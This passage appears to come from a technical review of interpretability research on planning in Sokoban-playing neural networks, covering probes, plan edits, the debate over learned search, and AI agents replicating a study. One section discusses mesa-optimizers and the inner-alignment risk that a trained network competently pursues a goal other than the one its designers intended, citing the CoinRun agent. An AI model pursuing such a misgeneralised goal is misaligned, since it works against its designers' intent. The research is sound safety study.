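The researchers labelled the original network's channels by eye but used an automatic method for the new networks. It measures how well each channel predicts future moves in each direction, allowing for displaced channels and for channels that mark moves with negative numbers. A channel gets a label if its AUC is above 95%. It counts as long-term if it predicts moves 50 steps ahead better than it predicts the next move, and as short-term if the reverse is true.

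| Network | Box channels | Agent channels | Of these, long-term | Of these, short-term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 31 | 7 | 5 | 33 |
| New run 1 | 21 | 7 | 2 | 26 |
| New run 2 | 28 | 8 | 5 | 31 |
| New run 3 | 27 | 8 | 5 | 30 |
| New run 4 | 27 | 6 | 5 | 28 |

Each new network also has three or four grid-next-action channels and three or four pooled-next-action channels. The group had found four of each by hand in the original network.

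The counts are useful for comparing the networks, but the labels are rough. When the group checked the method against its hand-made labels for the original network, the F1 score for box and agent channels was 73.7%. The method found 31 box channels, while the group had labelled only 20 by hand. The method may be counting some of the combined channels, which mark moves in several directions.

The kernels look similar too, since in all the networks the average kernel between box channels for the same direction copies activation one square forward or backward. The evidence for competition is less uniform. The group writes that "most" of the networks show the expected pattern, in which each direction strengthens itself and its connections to other directions are "negative or weaker". A connection that is weaker but still positive would not suppress a rival route.

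The results make it unlikely that path channels are an accident of one training run. But Taufeeque and colleagues did not edit any of these four networks, and nobody has tested whether overwriting their path channels changes what the agents do. All five networks share the same design, training levels and rewards, so the results don't show whether a different kind of network would learn the same solution.

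### A smaller DRC and a network without memory

The FAR.AI group also trained probes on two other designs, one of which was the smaller DRC(1,1). On medium levels, its box-directions probe reached an F1 score of 72.3%. The probe predicted the next few pushes well but was worse than the DRC(3,3) probe at predicting distant ones. DRC(1,1) solves only 28.1% of medium levels.

This DRC(1,1) network may be unrepresentative. The group's training curves for DRC(3,3) and the ResNet matched Guez and colleagues' published curves, but its DRC(1,1) runs were unstable and their curves did not match. Some of the network's weakness in long-range planning could therefore come from its training run rather than its small size.

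The other design was the ResNet, which has no memory. Its probe reached an F1 score of 84.5% and predicted about 80% of moves 50 steps before they happened. The F1 score is close to that for DRC(3,3), although the levels were easier. The probe read 1,024 numbers per square from all the ResNet's layers. Probes that read only one layer scored at most 63.9%, so different layers probably compute different parts of the plan.

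A network can evidently produce a long and fairly accurate plan in one pass, without carrying anything over from earlier steps. An accurate probe therefore does not show that a network has been improving its plan over time. For the DRC agents, the evidence of such improvement is that probe scores rise during thinking steps and that erasing the memory in the path channels does damage.

The FAR.AI paper's introduction describes the ResNet as having a "causal plan representation", but the appendix on the ResNet reports only decoding. Decoding alone doesn't meet the group's definition of a causally represented plan. The DRC(1,1) experiments also included only decoding and extra thinking steps, with no edits.

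### Computing across steps or within them

The DRC agents can improve a plan by running several ticks within a step and by carrying their state over to the next step. Two studies from 2026 each kept only one of these abilities.

*Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* compared agents that carry their state between steps but run through their layers only once per step with similar agents that carry no state. The researchers kept the total computation per step about the same and varied how much of it came from layers in sequence and how much from blocks working in parallel.

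The agents with memory did best with two to four layers. Those without memory did worse overall and needed more layers. With the largest amount of computation, they were still improving at 16 layers. This makes sense if a plan needs a certain number of operations in sequence, because an agent with memory can spread them over several moves, while one without has to fit them all into a single step.

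The study's probes, modelled on those of Bush and colleagues, support this explanation. They showed that the two-layer agent's plan caught up with the four-layer agent's within a few steps. The researchers set each probe so that about 93% of the moves it marked were correct, then measured how many of the agent's future moves it found. The main experiments only decoded these plans, and the paper relies on Bush and colleagues for the claim that such plans affect behaviour.

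The agent in *Looped Actor* (Rusch, Seyde and colleagues, 2026) has no memory between steps, but it can apply the same transformer block up to 16 times before each move. It stops when another loop barely changes its move probabilities. An easy position can therefore take fewer loops than a hard one, whereas DRC(3,3) always runs three ticks.

Looped Actor solved about twice as many unfiltered Boxoban levels as a transformer with 16 separate blocks and 16 times as many parameters. It also beat a DRC(3,3) that the researchers had modified to have no memory between steps, so we can't tell from this result how it would do against the Cambridge or FAR.AI agent.

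To test whether the loops build up a plan, the researchers trained probes to predict future pushes on 50,000 levels the agent had not trained on. Each probe predicts one of the four boxes and one of the four directions, so random guessing would be right about 6% of the time.

| Push to predict | Accuracy after 1 loop | Accuracy after 16 loops |
|---|---|---|
| Next | 50% | 75% |
| Fourth | 30% | 45% |
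| Sixteenth | 27% | 30% |

Probes trained on the input before any looping predicted the next push correctly 27% of the time and the sixteenth push 16% of the time. So even a single loop adds information about distant pushes, but further loops mostly help predict near ones.

The labels for these probes come from optimal solutions found by a solver, whereas those for the DRC probes came from what the agent later did. A high score therefore means that the network's state contains information about a good solution, but the agent may not follow it. These probes are also more powerful than the DRC ones, because each reads the whole board at once and could partly solve the level itself. Their low scores on the raw input make this less likely but don't rule it out, since a probe might do more with partly processed input.

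In episodes that the agent solved, the number of loops also rose with the number of pushes remaining, from about 6 with one push left to more than 10 with 19 left. Failed episodes showed no clear relationship. For the FAR.AI agent, levels that needed more thinking steps also tended to have longer solutions, but Looped Actor doesn't have to walk in circles to get more time.

The extra loops improve its play. Versions that always ran four or eight loops solved fewer levels, while one that always ran 16 did as well as the adaptive version but took much longer. But changing the number of loops, like adding thinking steps, tests only the effect of computing time. The main experiments included no edits to the decoded pushes. One could write a different push into the state halfway through the loops and see whether the agent makes it. Later loops might well restore the original push, because the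 researchers designed the loops to converge on a stable state and they feed in the board again each time. The FAR.AI agent, similarly, often returned to a better plan once the editing stopped.

Rusch and colleagues trained the same kind of agent on robot-arm tasks and the sliding-block puzzle Rush Hour, and it did well on those too. They looked for decodable plans only on Boxoban.

### AI agents repeat the Cambridge study

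Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, tested how many findings from the Cambridge study by Bush and colleagues a group of AI agents would rediscover. They gave the agents a trained Sokoban network, the game and the question of whether the network forms internal plans, but withheld the paper and disabled internet access.

The agents worked in Station, a simulated research community in which they choose their own projects, run experiments, and publish papers for each other. Each run began with six agents: three based on Gemini 3.1 Pro, two on Claude Opus 4.8 and one on GPT-5.5. One agent became a supervisor, who held the others to their chosen research direction for at least 60 rounds. Every 50 rounds, the agents had to review their own work from the viewpoint of a human expert. After 300 rounds, a separate AI agent combined the results into a report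 of about 8,000 words.

Before the runs, Du and Chung divided the main findings of the Cambridge paper into 11 items. A report got credit for an item only if it stated essentially the same finding and supported it with experimental evidence. The table gives the averages over three runs.

| Type of finding | Items | Average share recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Reading future moves with probes | 4 | 99.1% |
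| How plans form and change | 4 | 63.9% |
| Editing the plan | 3 | 60.5% |
| All | 11 | 75.8% (8.33 items) |

Two other AI research systems, given at least as much time for experiments, did far worse. Codex Multiagent-v2 recovered 6.1% of the items, and AI Scientist-v2 recovered between 6.1% and 19.2%, depending on the model it used. From their research records, it seems that early on they chose unsuitable things to probe for, which held back all their later work.

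The Station agents nearly always found that a simple probe on a single square could predict moves several steps ahead, but they had more trouble using those probes to change the network's behaviour. The three editing items were that an edit changes the plan as intended, uses a direction learned by a probe, and steers the agent onto the longer route in levels with one short and one long route. No run averaged more than two of the three. The third item describes a particular experiment as much as a fact about the network, so agents could have edited the plan successfully in another way and still missed it. Du and Chung report scores for each type of finding, not for each item, so we can't tell how often this happened.

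The agents also failed to discover that routes grow both forward from boxes and backward from targets. To see this, they would have had to go beyond building an accurate probe and decode the plan tick by tick, looking at where the arrows first appeared. Their failure is not evidence against the finding, which Taufeeque and colleagues later supported by examining the kernels of their own network.

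When Du and Chung removed both the supervisor and the regular reviews, the share of findings recovered fell from 75.8% to 57.9%, and recovery of the editing findings dropped markedly. Those findings depend on earlier ones, since an agent first needs a good probe and then has to keep working with it. Without the supervisor and reviews, agents more often switched to probing for something else.

This is a limited replication of the Cambridge study. Stephen Chung is an author of both papers, and the AI agents received a setup drawn from the original study, so the results don't extend the findings to a new network or game. The scores measure only whether a report contained a supported finding, not how often the agents' edits worked, so we can't compare the agents' success rates with those of Bush and colleagues.

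The automated grading seems reliable. An author of the Cambridge paper graded six reports without knowing which system had written them and agreed with the automated grades on 64 of 66 judgments.

The AI models may also have seen the original findings during training. The Cambridge paper came out in April 2025, and the models' training data ends between January 2025 and January 2026. Du and Chung point out that the other two systems used the same models and recovered little, and that asking the models directly did not produce most of the findings either. The agents missed the two-way growth of routes, one of the paper's main conclusions, which also suggests that they weren't simply recalling the paper.

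Du and Chung also asked one of the Cambridge paper's authors to rate 24 proposals by the agents for research beyond the paper's findings. The author scored three-quarters of them 1 or 2 out of 5 because they focused on minor details that would reveal little about how the network plans.

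## Whether the agent searches and pursues a goal of its own

Both groups could change what their agents did by overwriting a stored plan, but they disagree about how to describe the way the agents produce it. Bush and colleagues say their agent plans through a learned search. Taufeeque and colleagues at first doubted that their agent searches, then described its algorithm as a kind of search, and later called it "planning-like". The disagreement is partly about definitions, because a network can meet Bush and colleagues' definition of planning without meeting Taufeeque and colleagues' definition of search.

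### Revising one plan or choosing between several

By the Cambridge definition, an agent plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence its actions. This is close to the classical AI definition, where planning means searching for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal.

In the May 2025 version of their paper, Taufeeque and colleagues distinguished having a plan from searching for one. They defined search as generating several complete or partial plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes, and selecting the plan with the highest value.

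Suppose the network forms a route for a box, the route turns out to be blocked, and the network replaces it with another. Bush and colleagues would accept this as a sign of evaluation, because the network formed a plan and then improved it. But if only one route existed at any time, the network never had two plans to compare, so it wasn't searching in the FAR.AI sense.

| | Planning (Bush and colleagues) | Search (Taufeeque and colleagues) | Evidence from the agents |
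|---|---|---|---|
| Plans | The agent forms plans | It generates several competing plans | Probes and path channels show routes; two rival routes were active together on a purpose-built level |
| Evaluation | It predicts their consequences | It predicts their outcomes and gives each a value | Blocked or conflicting routes change; a probe for the value of each plan failed |
| Choice | The plans influence its actions | It selects the plan with the highest value | Edits redirect the agent and boxes; stronger routes suppress weaker ones |

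The edits give good evidence that the agents form plans and act on them. It is harder to show that they evaluate those plans, and much of the Cambridge evidence for this consists of pictures of routes changing. Bush and colleagues also tested for evaluation with levels like their Cutoff levels, where pushing the nearest box onto its target seals off a corridor. They made 80 levels for each of four corridor lengths. The agent needed more thinking steps to solve at least half of the levels as the corridor got longer: none at 2 squares, one at 6, two at 10 and three at 14.

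The decoded plans suggest why. In examples with the longest corridor, the agent at first planned to push the nearby box straight onto the target. During the thinking steps, a path grew backward from the far end of the corridor. When the path reached the entrance, the plan for the nearby box changed.

The network can therefore abandon a push because of a problem that would arise much later, which is good evidence of evaluation in the Cambridge sense. Search would explain why longer corridors take more time, but so would a single plan that changes when two of its parts conflict. The agent's path can't conflict with the box's route until the path has grown back to the entrance, which takes longer in a longer corridor.

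To evaluate a plan, the network also needs a way to predict what the plan's moves will do. Bush and colleagues suggest that the agent has an "implicit" model of the game, because its cell state matches the layout of the board and encodes the pushes that will result from its moves. But their probes' labels cover only what the agent goes on to do, whereas a model should also predict the results of moves the agent considers and rejects.

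The plan extension kernels of the FAR.AI agent are a better candidate for a model. They reflect how a push moves a box, and the network applies them to every route, including those it later abandons. But they are only part of a model, because they don't account for whether the agent can walk to the side of the box it has to push from.

### How the FAR.AI group's description changed

In 2024, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues concluded that "training incentivizes planning capabilities". They based this on the agent's pacing and on the benefit of thinking steps. In a summary for general readers that year, Taufeeque and colleagues called the network a mesa-optimizer, meaning a trained system that itself optimizes for a goal, but they described finding where networks evaluate plans as future work.

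The May 2025 version was more cautious. It stated, with low confidence, that DRC(3,3) does not search by generating several plans, evaluating them and selecting the best. The researchers had failed to find each plan's value with a probe, and the agent's need for thinking steps did not match how much work A\* did on a level. They had seen the decoded plan for a box change from one route to another, but had not found two plans represented at the same time. They wrote that the agent might search with a different heuristic, and that the rest of their evidence fitted both search and gradually refining a plan. Elsewhere, the paper describes this refinement as "akin to doing a heuristic search".

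A month later, four of the same researchers published *Interpreting learned search*. They now described parts of the network as analogues of a transition model and a value function, and compared how it builds routes to standard bidirectional search. They also had evidence that the May paper lacked. On the level with two equally good routes, both were active at once before one suppressed the other.

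The December 2025 revision removed "search" from the title. Its abstract says that the kernels represent "part of a learned transition model" and refers to a "bidirectional planning-like algorithm". It doesn't mention a value function. This was a change of emphasis more than a retraction, because an appendix still lists four components of a search algorithm and says that parts of the network correspond to them:

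- a representation of states
- a transition model
- a heuristic for deciding what to expand next
- a value function for choosing the final plan

In their slides for the 2026 conference, Taufeeque and colleagues say they can identify "sort of a value function".

The main open question under the group's definition of search is therefore whether the network assigns values to its plans. The two active routes show that it can represent alternatives, at least on a level built for the purpose, but not that it predicts how good each would be.

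### Whether the strength of a route is a value

The agent has a value function, its output $v$, which estimates the reward still to come. The group claims that the activations in the path channels play a similar role inside the network and determine which routes it keeps.

There is a good case for comparing the network's planning to conventional game-tree search. Positive activations spread from boxes and targets, negative ones spread back from obstacles, and the network selects the stronger direction where two routes compete. The activation on one square can therefore depend on whether the route is blocked several squares away. A game-tree search similarly passes a bad result back to the moves that led to it, but the network's kernels carry this information both forward and backward along a route.

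But a value function should also rank routes by the reward they lead to. Suppose one box remains, the agent is already in position to push it, and the level will be finished in $n$ moves. The last push earns 1 point for the box and 10 for the level, and every move carries the penalty of 0.1, so the discounted return is

$$G = 11\gamma^{\,n-1} - 0.1\,\frac{1-\gamma^{\,n}}{1-\gamma}$$

With $\gamma = 0.97$, this gives about 8.5 for a seven-push route and 6.5 for a 13-push route. A good value function would score the shorter route about two points higher, but in one test the network chose the 13-square route over the seven-square one. The group says the values in the path channels "do not capture plan length at all".

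If the network usually prefers short routes only because they connect first, a route's strength shows that the network has found a connection and how well the kernels have supported it, but not how much reward the route would earn.

This would still be a useful kind of evaluation. In the example above, six extra pushes lower the return by about two points, while never placing the last box loses the 11 points for finishing. A network that reliably rejects blocked routes and takes the first one that works will get most of the reward, even if it sometimes takes a detour.

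The failure of the probe for expected reward neither refutes nor supports the comparison with a value function. The network may spread a plan's value over all the squares of a route, in which case a probe for a single number could miss it, or the activations may not track expected reward.

A direct test would use ordinary levels on which two routes compete. The experimenters could record each route's strength, then use edits to make the agent follow each one on separate runs. If strength works as a value, the stronger route should usually earn more reward, even when the two routes are equally long and connect at the same time.

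The group also suggests that the network computes its output $v$ by counting the active squares in the path channels. If so, $v$ would depend on the path's length even though length didn't affect the choice of route. Experimenters could test this by adding a harmless detour to the stored plan and checking whether $v$ falls.

### The claim to have found a mesa-optimizer

Evan Hubinger and colleagues introduced the term "mesa-optimizer" in 2019 to describe a risk in training AI systems. Training favours networks that earn high reward, so a network that pursues a goal through its own internal reasoning might have a goal that led to high reward during training but differs from what its designers wanted. In new situations, it could then pursue the wrong goal very competently. Ensuring that the learned goal is desirable is called inner alignment. The FAR.AI group studies the Sokoban network partly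 to learn how to tell whether a network is an optimizer and what its goal is.

*Interpreting learned search* claims to settle whether mesa-optimizers that act as agents can exist by presenting one, and it points to the network's planning process and learned value function. The 2026 slides also call the network a "concrete example of a mesa-optimizer", but they define optimization as considering many plans and picking the best by some criterion. By this definition, the evidence that the network is a mesa-optimizer can't be stronger than the evidence that it searches.

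The claim is easier to defend under a looser definition, but it is also less informative. *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends* calls its maze network "technically a learned optimizer" because it can connect any two points, but adds that the network's limited range of goals makes it not very useful for studying more capable mesa-optimizers. The Sokoban agent does more, handling several boxes and choosing between routes, but all its known planning is still for getting boxes onto targets.

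The group argues that this goal differs from the training reward in "benign ways", because the reward penalises every step while the path channels don't account for route length. This could mean that the agent has a slightly different goal, or only that it pursues the trained goal with an imperfect shortcut. The shortcut rarely loses much reward in ordinary play, because the agent usually takes the shorter route anyway.

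The CoinRun agent that ran past a coin placed directly in front of it is a clearer example of an agent learning a goal other than the intended one. The experimenters had changed only the level and had not edited the network. There is no comparable evidence of the Sokoban agent competently pursuing anything other than solving levels. In rare cases it pushes a box on and off a target indefinitely, but this looks more like a planning failure than a different goal.

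The edits also leave the agent's goal largely untested. They changed its routes, its next moves and its response to walls, but did not give it a different goal. Writing a false target into the channels that mark targets would show whether those marks attract routes. But if the agent then pushed a box to the false target, it could still have the same goal and just be wrong about where the targets are.

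A better test would change the filters that start routes at targets so that they respond to some other feature, such as a particular kind of floor square. If the agent then moved boxes to those squares as competently as it had moved them to targets, its goal would be largely separate from its planning machinery. If it failed, a likely reason would be that other parts of the network, such as those that stop finished routes or prevent deadlocks, also depend on the real targets.

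### Search-like patterns without the supposed mechanism

A network can also appear to search when the supposed search has little effect on its answers. In *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) studied language models whose intermediate reasoning steps, called latent thoughts, are lists of numbers instead of words. One such model, Coconut, feeds each latent thought back in as its next input. Earlier researchers had decoded its thoughts while it followed chains of links through a graph, and concluded that it explored many paths at once in a breadth-first search. As the thoughts progressed, the model gave more probability to the nodes that led to the answer.

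Aswal and colleagues compared Coconut with a control model that had the same format and training stages but used learned placeholder tokens instead of feeding its thoughts back in. This control showed the same search-like pattern. A second control kept the feedback but mixed up the training stages, and its pattern was reversed. The pattern therefore did not depend specifically on the feedback that was supposed to produce the search.

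Removing the thoughts also had almost no effect on Coconut's answers to the graph questions, where its accuracy went from 98.0% to 97.8%. On arithmetic problems, however, removing them lowered its accuracy from 35.7% to 7.7%. The importance of this kind of intermediate state can evidently depend on the task.

The Sokoban experiments include several of the checks this study calls for, such as probing the raw board, making edits along random directions, and erasing the memory of other channels for comparison. Unlike Coconut's thoughts on the graph questions, the stored plans clearly affect what the agents do.

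The comparisons with other networks are weaker evidence about search. Like the FAR.AI group, Bush and colleagues found evidence of plans in a ResNet. They also report evidence of planning in DRC agents without the extra ticks and in one that plays a different game, Mini PacMan. Since decodable plans aren't unique to networks that repeat their computation, they don't by themselves show that repeated computation carries out a search. All these networks may plan, or any network that plays Sokoban well may have to compute where the boxes will go, whatever method it uses.

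A control to test whether the network evaluates routes would need to change the training, as Aswal and colleagues did when they mixed up Coconut's stages. One could train another DRC(3,3) only on levels where every box can take its shortest route without blocking another box or the agent. This training would do little to reward evaluating routes by their later consequences. If the new network's decoded plans on the Cambridge group's levels still switched away from routes that would cut off the agent, such switches would be weak evidence of learned evaluation. The evidence would be much stronger if only the normally trained network made them.

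Even then, researchers would need edits to find out how the network makes the switch. Aswal and colleagues note that several explanations can fit the same intervention, and the FAR.AI group's wall edit is an example. When the group made the negative activation at a wall positive, the network kept its blocked route. We would expect this if the negative activation were a low value passed back along the route, but also if it were just part of a local rule for erasing dead ends.
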